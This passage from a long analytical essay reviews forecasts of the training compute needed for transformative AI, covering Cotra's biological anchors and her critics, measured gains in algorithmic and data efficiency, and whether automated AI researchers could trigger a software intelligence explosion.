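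Byrnes adds that the trained parameters would eventually leak, and that people could then change the system's behaviour by fine-tuning it, which takes far less compute than training from scratch. Even if training continues to require a lot of compute, monitoring data centres would mainly control who builds the first AGI and when. Controlling who uses it afterwards would depend on how well the developers protected the parameters.

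## The 2020 biological anchors forecast of training compute

By most estimates of the brain's computing rate, a person's brain uses less compute from birth to adulthood than GPT-6 Astra's training run did. Ajeya Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, also started from the brain's computing rate, but her central estimate of the training compute AI would need is millions of times what Astra's run used. She assumed that machines would learn much as neural networks did in 2020, and that they would get useful feedback on some necessary skills only after hours or years of practice.

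Open Philanthropy asked Ajeya Cotra, one of its senior researchers, when human-level AI would arrive, according to the blogger Scott Alexander's article *Biological Anchors* (Astral Codex Ten, 2022). Her report is about transformative AI, meaning a model that, once many copies of it were running, would change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. She pictures annual economic growth rising from about 3 percent to 30 percent. An AI could meet the definition of AGI some years before it had that effect.

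Cotra estimates how much compute it would take to train such a model with 2020 algorithms and network designs. She uses six anchors, which are quantities from biology that she converts into FLOP. Each anchor gives a probability distribution that covers many orders of magnitude, and the table shows its median. An anchor's weight is the probability she gives to it being the right one.

| Anchor | Starting point | Median (FLOP) | Weight |
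|---|---|---|---|
| Human lifetime | The brain's computation from birth to age 32 | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | A brain-sized network that gets feedback after about half a minute | 10³¹ | 20% |
| Genome | A network with as many parameters as the genome has bytes, and feedback after years | 3 × 10³³ | 10% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | A brain-sized network that gets feedback after about nine hours | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
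| Neural network, long horizon | A brain-sized network that gets feedback after about a year | 10³⁸ | 15% |
| Evolution | All computation in animal nervous systems since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% |
| None of these | More than the evolution anchor predicts | None given | 10% |

Adding the weights in order from the smallest anchor brings the total past 50 percent at the medium-horizon anchor, so the median of the combined distribution is around 10³⁴ FLOP. The largest training run of 2019, DeepMind's AlphaStar, used about 10²³ FLOP.

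### Working out the lifetime and evolution anchors

For the lifetime anchor, Cotra multiplies a brain computing rate of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, Carlsmith's central estimate, by the 32 years it takes a person to reach peak productivity:

10¹⁵ FLOP/s × 10⁹ seconds = 10²⁴ FLOP

She then multiplies the result by 1,000, a number she calls somewhat arbitrary, because she expects machines to learn less efficiently than children. GPT-3's training text would take a person about 100 lifetimes to read, and GPT-3 was far from transformative. Babies may also be born with useful assumptions that developers would have to find by trial and error. Manufactured things also tend to cost 1,000 to 100,000 times as much to make as their natural counterparts. The extra factor gives 10²⁷ FLOP, and a correction for what companies could already afford raises the median to 10²⁸.

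The evolution anchor covers roughly 600 million years, which she rounds to 10¹⁶ seconds. She assumes that the average ancestor was about as simple as a nematode worm, with a nervous system that does 10,000 FLOP/s, and that 10²¹ such animals were alive at any time:

10²¹ animals × 10⁴ FLOP/s × 10¹⁶ seconds = 10⁴¹ FLOP

Nematodes matter to the estimate because they are so numerous that those alive today do about as much computing in total as all living people. The estimate excludes the computation needed to simulate the animals' environment, which could add many orders of magnitude.

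Cotra still thinks 10⁴¹ FLOP is probably more than enough, and gives a 90 percent chance that this much compute or less would be enough. This is because population sizes depended on food and space, not on how many animals an efficient search would need, and because survival is a noisy measure of ability. By her count, training AlphaStar to play StarCraft used less compute than one second of evolution, yet the first animals with neurons could not have played the game.

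### Horizon length

AI Futures Project's *Beyond The Last Horizon* quotes Cotra's definition of effective horizon length, which is how much data a model must process, on average, before it is clear whether a small change to the model has made it better or worse. This takes about one token for a model that predicts text, but it might take years for a model that runs a company. She measures the horizon in subjective seconds, each of which is the time a model takes to process as much data as a person does in one second, or three to four words of reading.

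Her formula for training compute is

C = F × H × K × P^α

Here F is the compute per subjective second, H is the horizon length and P is the number of parameters. K × P^α is the number of examples the model needs, and each example lasts for one horizon. The exponent α is about 0.8, so a model with twice as many parameters needs about 1.74 times as many examples. In a sample calculation, Cotra uses K = 1,700.

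For the neural-network anchors, F is 10¹⁶, ten times the brain's rate, because she expects the designs of 2020 to be less efficient than the brain. P is 3 × 10¹⁴, which is within the range of estimates for the brain's synapses. The model then needs about 6.5 × 10¹⁴ examples. With the short horizon's median of 32 seconds, the formula gives

10¹⁶ × 32 × 6.5 × 10¹⁴ ≈ 2 × 10³² FLOP

The calculation gives 2 × 10³⁵ FLOP for a horizon of 8.8 hours and 2 × 10³⁸ FLOP for a horizon of a year. The published medians are 2 to 20 times lower, presumably because Cotra combined whole distributions instead of their central values. Lengthening the horizon from half a minute to a year multiplies the compute by a million, although the model and the number of examples stay the same.

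Cotra expects long horizons because she thinks a transformative model would have to learn new skills about as efficiently as people do. The standard training procedure is far less efficient, and as of 2020 it had not improved much in decades. Developers might therefore have to use it to find a model with a better learning method of its own, which is called meta-learning. Evolution seems to have found the human learning method by testing animals over generations that lasted months or years.

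She also gives reasons why the horizon could be much shorter. People can immediately reward a model for steps that they know will pay off later, as parents do when they praise a child for doing homework. A model can also learn short steps of reasoning and chain them together. Some skills transfer to longer tasks without extra training, as arithmetic does to larger numbers.

Most training problems mix short and long horizons, and the average horizon depends heavily on the mix. Suppose a problem has ten horizon lengths, each ten times the one before, from one second to 32 years. If 80 percent of the examples have the shortest horizon, 80 percent of the rest have the next shortest, and so on, the average is 15 minutes. If the share at each step is 20 percent instead, the average is 4.4 years. Cotra called horizon length her biggest source of uncertainty.

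The genome anchor combines a long horizon with far fewer parameters, 750 million, one for each byte in the genome. Evolution searched over genomes rather than finished brains, so a developer might also be able to search a small space. Cotra doubts that anyone could quickly design such a network, which would have to do millions of operations per parameter at each step. She finds the anchor more useful as a guide to how many long examples an ordinary network would need.

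She tested the idea on learning an unfamiliar video game as fast as a person does. With an hour-long horizon and a model of 3 billion parameters, her formula gives 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which would have cost about 200 million dollars in 2020. If the size of the genome set the amount of data instead, the cost would have been 2 or 3 million dollars. Researchers had already tried and failed to build such a learner, so she took this low estimate as evidence against the genome anchor.

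### The forecast dates and Cotra's revisions

Cotra combined these requirements with forecasts of algorithmic efficiency, chip prices and spending. According to Epoch AI, her model gave a 10 percent chance of affordable transformative AI by 2031, 50 percent by 2052 and about 78 percent by 2100. She rounded the median to 2050.

Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) reports that removing every anchor except the medium horizon barely changes the forecast's median date, because the high and low anchors cancel out.

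By 2022 Cotra's median had moved to 2040. Her *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (2022) gives a 15 percent probability of transformative AI by 2030, 35 percent by 2036 and 60 percent by 2050. Her estimate moved earlier because she had lowered the bar for what counts as transformative, thought short-horizon training might be enough, and had seen faster progress than she expected. Possible regulation and the huge investment required were reasons for a later date. In a later comment she gave 25 percent by 2028 and 50 percent by 2031 or 2032, though for a weaker milestone than the one in her 2020 report.

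A commenter on the *Two-year update* pointed out that it ignored the Chinchilla scaling law, which implies longer timelines because it requires more data than Cotra's exponent of 0.8 does. At 20 tokens per parameter, a network with 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters needs 6 × 10¹⁵ tokens. If each token counts as one example, that is about nine times as much data as Cotra's formula gives, so the neural-network anchors would rise by about an order of magnitude.

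### Yudkowsky's objection

Eliezer Yudkowsky thought the approach was mistaken. Evolution's total is the compute used by a blind search, and the brain's computing rate is that of one finished design, but people could devise a method that needs far less compute than either suggests. He expected a change of method too large to describe as a steady gain in efficiency. Astral Codex Ten compares this to the invention of the aeroplane, which nobody could build in 1900 but people could by 1920.

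According to Astral Codex Ten, Yudkowsky reluctantly offered a biological comparison of his own. He placed the right anchor for training somewhere between evolution, which finds good designs by chance, and a human childhood, in which a capable learner gets as much as it can from its experience. By Cotra's figures, that range runs from 10²⁴ to 10⁴¹ FLOP, which is far too wide to use for planning.

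Holden Karnofsky defends the report as a way to set limits on when transformative AI will arrive, rather than predict the exact year. He argues on his blog, Cold Takes, that if trends continue, even the training runs implied by the most demanding anchors will probably become affordable this century. Epoch AI similarly describes the forecast date as a "soft upper bound", because training one huge model is an unusually brute-force way to build AI and someone may find a cheaper one.

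This is a good defence of the dates, but it means the medians can't be read as predictions of how much compute AGI will use. If someone finds a better method, the true requirement could be far below 10³⁴ FLOP without contradicting the report. The bound is also uncertain, since Cotra gave a 10 percent chance that even the evolution anchor is too low.

Events since 2020 have partly supported both Cotra and Yudkowsky. Astral Codex Ten finds that the kind of new paradigm Yudkowsky expected has not appeared, and that progress has come mostly from scale and measurable efficiency gains, as Cotra assumed. But Yudkowsky also argued that AI would arrive before the 2050s, either because deep learning would succeed sooner or because people would find a better method, and most forecasters now expect earlier dates too.

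### Whether the lifetime anchor deserves more weight

Cotra gave the lifetime anchor a weight of only 5 percent, partly because it implied AGI was already affordable. AlphaStar's 10²³ FLOP had cost about a million dollars, so 10²⁴ would have cost about ten million. Many companies could have paid that, or a hundred times as much, but none had produced a transformative model. She therefore ruled out every requirement below 10²³ FLOP and discounted those between 10²³ and 10²⁷, most heavily at the low end. This removed about 30 percent of the lifetime anchor's probability and 10 percent of the short-horizon anchor's.

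Steven Byrnes (2021), in *Brain-inspired AGI and the “lifetime anchor”*, replies that companies can't use an algorithm that nobody has discovered. He assumes for the sake of argument that the brain has such an algorithm, and that people will eventually discover it.

He also thinks the extra factor of 1,000 counts the same inefficiency twice. Carlsmith's 10¹⁵ FLOP/s already estimates what a computer would need to do the brain's work. At 5 billion FLOP per joule, a computer running at that rate would use 200 kilowatts, 10,000 times as much power as the brain. The estimate therefore includes machines' lower efficiency relative to living things before the factor of 1,000 is applied.

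Byrnes expects the correct factor to be well below one after programmers have spent a few years improving the code, since running the brain's method directly should take less compute than simulating neurons. Under his assumptions, he gives at least a 25 percent chance that training would cost less than $10 million and that the method would reach industrial scale within ten years of its discovery.

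The argument about double counting rebuts Cotra's comparison with manufactured goods, but it doesn't address the assumptions babies may inherit, which a developer would still have to find. Byrnes's reply about affordability is sound, but if the missing ingredient is an idea, the falling price of compute is little help in forecasting when AGI will arrive.

### Cannell's model of total learning compute

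Jacob Cannell also thinks a lifetime's compute is the right comparison, but he does not believe the brain has a secret method. In 2022 he proposed that the capability of a brain or neural network depends mainly on the total compute it uses for learning during its lifetime, provided it is flexible, learns efficiently and has enough memory for its data. Evolution's computation hardly counts in his model because a genome can pass on so little information.

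He estimated this total for a range of animals and machines and compared it with how capable they seem. The total is 10¹⁷ operations for a honeybee, about the same as for AlexNet, the image-recognition network that started the deep learning boom in 2012. It is 2 × 10²² for a raven, 3 × 10²³ for GPT-3 and 10²⁵ for a person. He concluded that humans have ordinary primate brains, only larger, and a longer childhood, and that language let them learn from earlier generations. He expected machines to match people between 2026 and 2032, and gave a 75 percent chance of AGI by 2032.

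Cannell's model is simple and fits his examples well, but he chose the examples himself, and there is no objective way to rank a Minecraft-playing program against a cat. In 2023, GPT-4 passed his compute figure for a person, and GPT-6 Astra later used about 100 times that figure. If capability depended on compute alone, GPT-4 should have been roughly as capable as a person. Cannell can answer that neural networks don't yet learn efficiently enough, since he expected AGI to need some new algorithms as well as scale. But then his formula can't predict anything until we know how efficient a learning method is.

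### How today's largest runs compare with the anchors

GPT-6 Astra's training run used nearly 10²⁷ FLOP, about a thousand times Cotra's unadjusted figure for a human lifetime. It also reached the top of the range that she had discounted in 2020 because companies could already have afforded training runs of that size.

The anchors are based on 2020 algorithms, so a fair comparison has to account for improvements since then. Astral Codex Ten cites an estimate, based on Epoch AI's data, that training becomes three times as efficient each year. Over six years that is a factor of about 730, which would make Astra's run equivalent to 7.3 × 10²⁹ FLOP in 2020. Cotra assumed that efficiency doubles every two to three years, which gives a factor of only four to eight over the same period.

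| Anchor | Median (FLOP, 2020 methods) | Compared with Astra's actual compute | Compared with Astra after a 730-fold efficiency gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human lifetime | 10²⁸ | 10 times more | 73 times less |
| Short horizon | 10³¹ | 10,000 times more | 14 times more |
| Genome | 3 × 10³³ | 3 million times more | 4,000 times more |
| Medium horizon | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30 million times more | 41,000 times more |
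| Long horizon | 10³⁸ | 100 billion times more | 140 million times more |
| Evolution | 10⁴¹ | 100 trillion times more | 140 billion times more |

People disagree about whether any current system is AGI, and none has raised economic growth tenfold. If none is AGI, Cotra's version of the lifetime anchor looks less likely. It gives about even odds that 10²⁸ FLOP is enough with 2020 methods, so it can be right only if the requirement is higher than that, or if efficiency has improved much more slowly than the estimate suggests. Byrnes's version is unaffected, because nobody has tried a brain-like method at this scale.

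If a training run of this size did not produce AGI, that would be only weak evidence for the higher anchors. The same result would be expected if neural networks lack some essential ability that more compute would not provide.

If Astra counts as AGI, 10²⁷ FLOP was enough with the methods of 2026, and a smaller run might have worked too. The medium-horizon median would be too high by a factor of at least about 41,000, and the long-horizon and evolution medians by far more. Someone could still defend these medians by arguing that transformative AI is a harder target than AGI.

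The short-horizon anchor may be the next to be tested. Astral Codex Ten estimates that compute and efficiency together grow 10.7-fold a year. At that rate, the largest runs would reach the short-horizon median about a year after Astra and the medium-horizon median after four and a half years.

Astral Codex Ten's argument that measurements have already ruled out a horizon of seconds confuses the length of a task with the delay before feedback in training. The argument relies on METR, a nonprofit that rates AI models by the length of the tasks they can complete, measured by how long each takes a skilled person. Models passed seconds long ago and now handle tasks that take hours, without having become AGI. But pretraining gives feedback on every token, so if a model trained largely this way can do hours of work, that is some evidence that short-horizon training is more effective than Cotra feared.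 The evidence isn't conclusive, because developers also use reinforcement learning on longer tasks.

### How newer models set the compute requirement

Forecasters at first updated Cotra's model without replacing its anchors. In 2023 Tom Davidson added the possibility that AI would speed up AI research, which moved the median forecast from 2053 to 2043. According to Astral Codex Ten, John Crox later reran Davidson's model with measured growth rates and got 2030. The blog attributes the later dates of the previous forecasts mainly to Cotra's forecast of algorithmic progress, but a commenter there noted that none of the reasons for Cotra's own 2022 revisions was simply a faster rate of algorithmic progress. The 2030 date doesn't confirm the anchors, because Crox changed the assumption about how fast compute grows, not the estimate of how much compute AGI needs.

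The AI Futures Project's forecasting model no longer uses biology for this step. It predicts when an AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) explains that the original version used METR's measurements of task length to estimate the effective compute (actual compute multiplied by gains in efficiency) this would take.

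Forecasters can check this requirement against each new AI model, unlike an estimate of how many worms were alive 500 million years ago. But they must extrapolate to tasks longer than anyone has measured well. The AI Futures team guessed that AI would need to handle tasks that take a few weeks to a few months before it could seriously speed up its own development. This milestone also covers only software work, so the compute it requires could be well below what AGI needs.

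## How much cheaper training has become since 2012

Forecasts that use effective compute depend on how quickly better methods reduce the compute needed to train a given model. If the compute needed fell threefold every year, a training run that costs a billion dollars today would cost about 150,000 dollars in eight years, even if chips did not improve. Estimates of the rate range from less than twofold to sixtyfold a year, and recent experiments suggest that much of the measured gain occurs only in very large training runs.

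### How researchers measure the gain

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) defines the compute-equivalent gain of a new method as a function f(C), because the gain can depend on the size of the training run. If the old method reaches some loss with compute C, the new one reaches the same loss with C/f(C).

The most direct way to measure the gain is to train networks with both the old and new methods, but researchers have mostly estimated the long-run trend from records of existing models. Some pick a level of performance, find the least compute any model had used to reach it by each date, and measure how fast that amount fell. Others fit a formula that relates performance to compute and date. Both approaches lack data because companies often don't disclose their compute and most benchmarks are useful for only a few years before models reach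 the top scores.

The early estimates were for image recognition. Hernandez and Brown found in 2020 that the compute needed to match AlexNet had fallen 44-fold between 2012 and 2019, or by a factor of 1.7 a year. Erdil and Besiroglu's 2022 estimate was a factor of 2.5 a year (0.4 orders of magnitude), according to Epoch AI's *direct approach interactive model*. For language models, Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that the compute needed had halved every eight months, falling about 22,000-fold over roughly a decade.

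Anson Ho, that study's first author, has since described its weaknesses in an essay for Epoch AI. The study assumed that every company's methods were equally good at any given date, which is clearly false. The researcher Parker Whitfill argued that correcting this could lower the estimated growth rate by as much as a factor of nine. With updated data, the study's 95 percent interval runs from 1.5-fold to 64-fold a year.

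### Estimates from 2025 and 2026

Ho's best guess in February 2026 was a gain of about tenfold a year, with an 80 percent interval from 2 to 50. The estimate includes improvements in data and post-training, which the 2024 study left out. As a rough check, he compared GPT-3 with gpt-oss-20b, a newer OpenAI model that used about the same training compute but did much better on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge. The difference implies a gain of two to five times a year.

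The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, published a higher estimate in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025). Its researcher Aaron Scher compared models from 2023 to 2025 by their scores on an index of widely used benchmarks. For each of several scores, he fitted a line through the models that had reached it with less compute than any earlier model. The compute needed to reach a given score fell 16-fold a year by the median line and about 60-fold by a weighted average. After considering other studies, Scher settled on an estimate of 20-fold a year, with an 80 percent interval from 2 to 200.

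One critic on LessWrong thought the method was unreliable because the lines for different scores fell by between twofold and 30,000-fold a year. The critic also suspected that two models with unusually wasteful training, Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, had inflated the result. When Scher removed both, the weighted average dropped to 44-fold but the median stayed at 16, and the critic conceded the point. Other objections are harder to answer. Developers increasingly tune their models to do well on benchmarks. Many newer models also reason at length before they answer, so some of the compute saved in training is used when the model runs.

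Comparing only a few models can also give absurd rates. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed about as well and used roughly a fifth of the training compute. If that rate continued for a year, training would become 5¹², or about 240 million, times more efficient.

Scher's figures measure catch-up progress, which is how quickly the compute needed to match existing performance falls. Frontier progress is how quickly better methods raise the best performance achievable with a given amount of compute. Catch-up can be faster because followers can distil the leader's model or train on text it has generated. Epoch AI points out that distilling a model that took 10²⁵ FLOP to train reduces the compute needed to match it, but doesn't let a developer surpass it with another 10²⁵ FLOP. The compute needed for the first AGI depends on frontier progress, while catch-up progress determines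 how soon others could afford to copy it.

### Testing the improvements one at a time

Gundlach's team tried to find out which changes had produced the 22,000-fold gain. They started with ablation experiments, replacing one part of a system with an older version and measuring how much worse the system got. They used a small transformer with 3.6 million parameters and measured the compute it needed to reach a loss of 5.3.

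Most of the improvements were small. Moving the normalisation step, which keeps the numbers inside the network in a manageable range, improved efficiency by a factor of 1.87. A better rule for adjusting the parameters gave a factor of 1.67, a better way of marking each token's position gave 1.44, and a newer activation function (the curve that shapes each unit's output) gave 1.17. The choice of learning-rate schedule made a difference of less than 5 percent.

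The improvements also produced a smaller combined gain than expected. The team compared the modern transformer with an LSTM, the type of network that transformers replaced. Multiplying the separate gains, including the one from switching to a transformer, predicted a 21.7-fold total gain, but the measured gain was 7.9-fold. For the improvements made since the first transformers, the predicted gain was 3.55-fold and the measured gain 1.33-fold. The likely reason is that the parts of each design suit one another. An old part would probably work worse in a modern design than in its original one, so swapping only that part exaggerates how much better the new part is.

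These measurements are rough. When the team compared individual training runs instead of lines fitted to many runs, the 7.9 became 5.9 and the 1.33 became 2.7. But in another experiment, reported by Josephson (2025) in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, three improvements together also gave a modest gain of about 3.5 in a model with 165 million parameters.

Gundlach and colleagues then added other studies' estimates of the gains from better data, better tokenizers and mixture-of-experts designs. This brought the total gain at small scale to about 76-fold, but 22,000 is still nearly 300 times as large.

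### A gain that grows with scale

The team found much of the missing gain when it trained LSTMs and transformers with between 1.6 million and 29 million parameters. The avoidable loss (the part above a perfect predictor's loss) fell as a power of compute, with an exponent of 0.067 for LSTMs and 0.093 for transformers. Halving the avoidable loss therefore takes about 31,000 times as much compute for an LSTM but only about 1,700 times as much for a transformer, so each halving increases the transformer's compute advantage about 18-fold.

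The transformer's advantage was a factor of 7.9 at the loss used in the ablation experiments and 29 at a lower loss. By contrast, a transformer without the later improvements had nearly the same exponent as a modern one, 0.089, so those improvements help about equally at every scale.

Switching from Kaplan's advice on model size to Chinchilla's also helps more in larger runs, because Kaplan's advice makes models increasingly too big for their data as runs grow. Gundlach and colleagues calculated this gain from the Chinchilla formula with its original rounded constants, which Besiroglu's team had already corrected, so the result is approximate.

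The table shows their reconstruction for a training run of 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, typical of notable models in 2023. The shares are on a logarithmic scale because the gains multiply.

| Change | Gain | Share of the logarithmic total |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to transformer | 352 | 72% |
| Kaplan's balance of size and data to Chinchilla's | 3.7 | 16% |
| Everything else they included | 2.6 | 12% |
| Total | 3,360 | 100% |

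Two changes account for 88 percent of the total. The total is 6.5 times smaller than 22,000. Better data, other improvements or errors in either figure could explain the difference.

The weakest part of the reconstruction is its estimate of the LSTM's performance at this scale. The largest LSTM run used only about 10¹⁷ FLOP, so the researchers had to extrapolate by five orders of magnitude. Varying the difference between the two exponents by 25 percent in either direction gives a total gain of anywhere from 485-fold to 35,860-fold. That range assumes that the measured loss at 10¹⁶ FLOP is right, and it is far wider without that assumption. Researchers have also spent years learning how to scale transformers, and an LSTM might scale better with similar effort. Still, the same two changes provide most of the gain in all of the paper's sensitivity tests.

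When an efficiency gain grows with scale, the apparent rate of progress depends on which older method researchers compare with. Suppose companies keep training larger mixture-of-experts transformers without inventing anything. Their efficiency would seem to improve by 63 percent a year compared with LSTMs, because that gap widens as the models grow, but it would not improve at all compared with ordinary transformers, because that gain stays at about twofold.

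Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI, used figures from an earlier version of Gundlach's paper to calculate that efficiency rose 21,400-fold between 2017 and 2025 as training runs grew, doubling about every 7 months. According to its *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, efficiency would have risen only 155-fold with compute fixed at 10¹⁸ FLOP, doubling about every 13 months. Nearly all of that 155-fold gain comes from the switch to transformers.

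Some of the gains that Gundlach's team treated as constant may also grow with compute. The team used a factor of 2 for mixture-of-experts designs, but Forethought cites one study that estimates a factor of 7 at 10²² FLOP and another that estimates 20 at 10²⁰ FLOP. Both studies found that the gain increases with compute.

### How much of the gain is better data

Gundlach's experiments all used text from the same web corpus, so they couldn't detect gains from better data. The AI researcher Beren Millidge argues in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) that data explains most of what people call algorithmic progress. His best example is Qwen3, a Chinese model that performs far better than Meta's older Llama 2 despite having nearly the same design and training setup. Llama 2 was trained mostly on loosely filtered web pages, while Qwen3 was also trained on large amounts of synthetic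 mathematics, code and questions like those in benchmarks. Millidge expects that Llama 2 would do better on questions about obscure forum posts from 2008, but nobody tests models on those.

Like Dwarkesh, he points to how much AI companies spend on examples written by experts. He sees this spending as a reason to expect AGI somewhat later.

Millidge admitted that he had no detailed evidence, and proposed training old and new designs on old and new data to see which mattered more. Dwarkesh and Han did almost exactly this for *Pretraining progress is mostly data* in September 2026. They took one published training recipe and one public corpus for each year from 2019 to 2025, then trained small models on combinations of these recipes and corpora, with up to 10¹⁹ FLOP. They scored the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks because comparing loss across models trained on different text would be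 unfair.

At 10¹⁹ FLOP, replacing the 2019 corpus with the 2025 one gave a 12.0-fold gain, while updating the recipe from GPT-2 to OLMo-2, a recent open model, gave a 3.7-fold gain. Dwarkesh and Han describe these gains as mostly independent, because adding the two effects explains 88 percent of the variation in benchmark scores. But independent gains in compute would multiply to about 44-fold, and the combined gain was 1.57-fold a year, or about 15-fold over six years. The improvements therefore seem to overlap, as they did in Gundlach's experiments.

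This is the best evidence for Millidge's view so far, but it depends heavily on the benchmarks. Models trained on the Pile, a corpus that includes computer code, patents and legal opinions, did worse than models trained on the older corpus of web pages linked from Reddit. Most of the benchmark questions were in ordinary English, so the extra variety probably didn't help. A test of programming could have ranked the corpora differently.

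The advantage of carefully chosen data may also shrink in larger runs. A large model can learn from almost any text, including bad text that would waste a small model's limited capacity, and strict filtering may leave it with too little training data. Forethought cites a study that found that, with enough compute, not filtering at all worked best. New designs, however, may matter more at scale than these experiments suggest, since many of them prevent large runs from becoming unstable or running out of memory.

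### Byrnes's breakdown

Steven Byrnes, in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026), argues that estimates of algorithmic progress mix several things. He thinks that, apart from the transformer and the Chinchilla correction, improvements to the learning method have given less than a tenfold gain since 2018, or about 30 percent a year. He also considers techniques for handling long texts important, but doesn't know how to quantify them. He counts better data and distillation separately, along with changes such as reinforcement learning that do more than make training cheaper.

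Engineers also find ways to run the same calculations faster on a given set of chips. Byrnes thinks these gains can't keep growing exponentially, because no chip can be busy more than 100 percent of the time. He suspects that Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, counts some of these gains twice when he guesses that efficiency improves about fourfold a year. Suppose a company buys more chips, and because they are hard to connect, its chips run at 40 percent of their rated speed instead of 60. If its engineers get them back to 60 percent, the company may record a 1.5-fold gain in efficiency. But an outsider who assumes the new chips run at the usual 60 percent has already counted that gain as extra compute.

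Byrnes checked his account against nanochat, the small model that Q Labs used for comparison. OpenAI spent about $43,000 training GPT-2 in 2019, and training nanochat to match it costs $73, a 600-fold saving. Byrnes suggests that the saving might combine a factor of 6 from cheaper hardware, 8 from better data, 5 from better learning methods and 2.5 from running the hardware more efficiently. Only better data and learning methods reduce the FLOP needed, so the compute-equivalent gain would be 40-fold over seven years, or 1.7-fold a year. He chose these factors to fit the total, so they show that his account is possible but are not independent evidence for it.

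Byrnes, who has no experience training language models, raised his estimate for learning methods from 3–5 to about 10 after readers objected. One reader listed more than a dozen techniques in recent Chinese models that Gundlach's team had not tested. Another argued that reinforcement learning should count as an efficiency gain because it lets a small model match a much larger one trained without it.

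### Why the trend can't simply be extended

Suppose that AGI takes 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP with today's methods, about the size of Grok 4's training run. Twenty years of brain activity at Byrnes's upper bound of 10¹⁴ FLOP/s comes to about 6 × 10²² FLOP. Reducing the first figure to the second takes a gain of about 8,300. At a steady annual rate, the time needed is

years = log(8,300) / log(annual gain)

| Annual gain | Source of the rate | Years needed |
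|---|---|---|
| 1.57 | Dwarkesh and Han, up to 10¹⁹ FLOP | 20 |
| 1.9 | Forethought, compute fixed at 10¹⁸ FLOP | 14 |
| 3 | Ho's 2024 study, rounded | 8 |
| 10 | Ho's 2026 guess | 4 |
| 20 | Scher's overall estimate of catch-up progress | 3 |

The faster rates are poor guides because they include gains from making training runs larger. If companies kept scaling up transformers and invented nothing, the measured gain over LSTMs would keep rising, but this AGI would still take 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train. Reducing that figure requires better methods or better data. The slower rates avoid this problem, but they come from tiny models and leave out synthetic data, expert-written examples and reinforcement learning.

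The distinction also matters for proposals to limit the size of training runs. Forethought discusses a proposed treaty that would cap them at 10²⁴ FLOP. The treaty's drafters also want to ban some AI research, partly because they expect the compute needed for a given capability to fall threefold a year. If much of that fall depends on larger runs, a cap would stay effective for longer and the ban would be less necessary. Companies could still distil existing models, though, since catch-up progress doesn't require a run larger than the leader's.

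### Could one discovery provide the whole gain?

Byrnes expects most of the reduction in compute to come from a single new method, but no method since 2012 has produced a reduction that large. The transformer comes closest. At the scale of 2023 training runs, it needs an estimated 352 times less compute than the LSTM. At 2017 scale, even the modern version of the transformer would have needed only about 77 times less. But this is the only such change of architecture since 2012, and one example is too few to tell how large the next gain might be.

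If a new method's advantage grew with compute as the transformer's advantage over the LSTM does, researchers could find it with small experiments. The transformer's advantage grows about 1.9-fold for every tenfold increase in the LSTM's compute. If the new method's advantage over the transformer grew at the same rate and reached 8,300-fold at 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, it would already be about 30-fold at 10¹⁸ FLOP. One gaming GPU can do that much compute in a few hours at full speed, so anyone who tried the method properly would notice the advantage.

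Other useful methods are harder to spot in small experiments. Josephson's example is multi-query attention, which reduces the memory a transformer needs. Its benefits weren't obvious when researchers tested it on small models in 2019, but it became important as models grew. Some methods that help large models even make small ones worse. Many other ideas look good in small experiments but fail in large ones, according to a researcher who worked on GPT-4.5, quoted by Epoch AI.

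Byrnes thinks the small gains since the transformer make a sudden jump more plausible. He takes them as a sign that researchers quickly get close to the best efficiency a method allows, so a new method might also become efficient soon after its discovery. He doesn't consider this strong evidence. It also applies only to how fast a new method would improve, not to whether a method 8,300 times as efficient exists.

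### What automated researchers could do without more compute

AI systems that do AI research might find such a method, or many small improvements quickly. Forecasters describe the possible feedback with a number r, where each doubling of the total research effort to date multiplies efficiency by 2^r. If r is above 1, each improvement helps these systems produce the next one sooner, and progress accelerates even without new chips, which is called a software intelligence explosion.

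Some published estimates of r are above 1 and others are below it, according to Epoch AI. They are based on efficiency improving threefold a year, so r would be higher if the true rate were tenfold. But they also include gains that came from larger training runs rather than research, which makes r too high. After weighing both corrections, Ho thinks an explosion is less likely than he used to. He still thinks there is about a 15 percent chance of a 100,000-fold gain in a year, compared with the 8,300-fold gain in the example.

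Forethought points out that scale-dependent gains could make an explosion either less or more likely. With compute fixed, researchers might soon use up the improvements that work at that scale. But each increase in compute could make new kinds of improvement possible, so if an explosion began after training runs had reached 10³² FLOP, there might be many improvements to find that don't exist at 10²⁷. We can't estimate how many from past progress, because all of it happened at smaller scales.

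Automated researchers would probably not need a full-sized training run to test every idea. Josephson thinks experiments on dozens or hundreds of data-centre chips may be enough to reveal gains that grow with scale. Companies already have many more chips than that, so a freeze on new computing would still leave room for a lot of research. Phil Trammell argues in a July 2026 report, summarised in Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, that even millions of automated researchers might still be held back by the difficulty of dividing up work and combining the results.

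Automated researchers may find better data more easily than better algorithms. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, observed that they could find many of the kinds of improvements made to past training corpora by trial and error, training models on different selections of text and comparing the results. A shortage of examples from real jobs could slow this down, but Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) argues that it wouldn't stop progress from accelerating. Selecting better web text will eventually stop helping, since most of the corpora Dwarkesh and Han tested are selections from the same collection of web pages. Further gains would then have to come from new sources or synthetic text.

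## What reinforcement learning costs in frontier models

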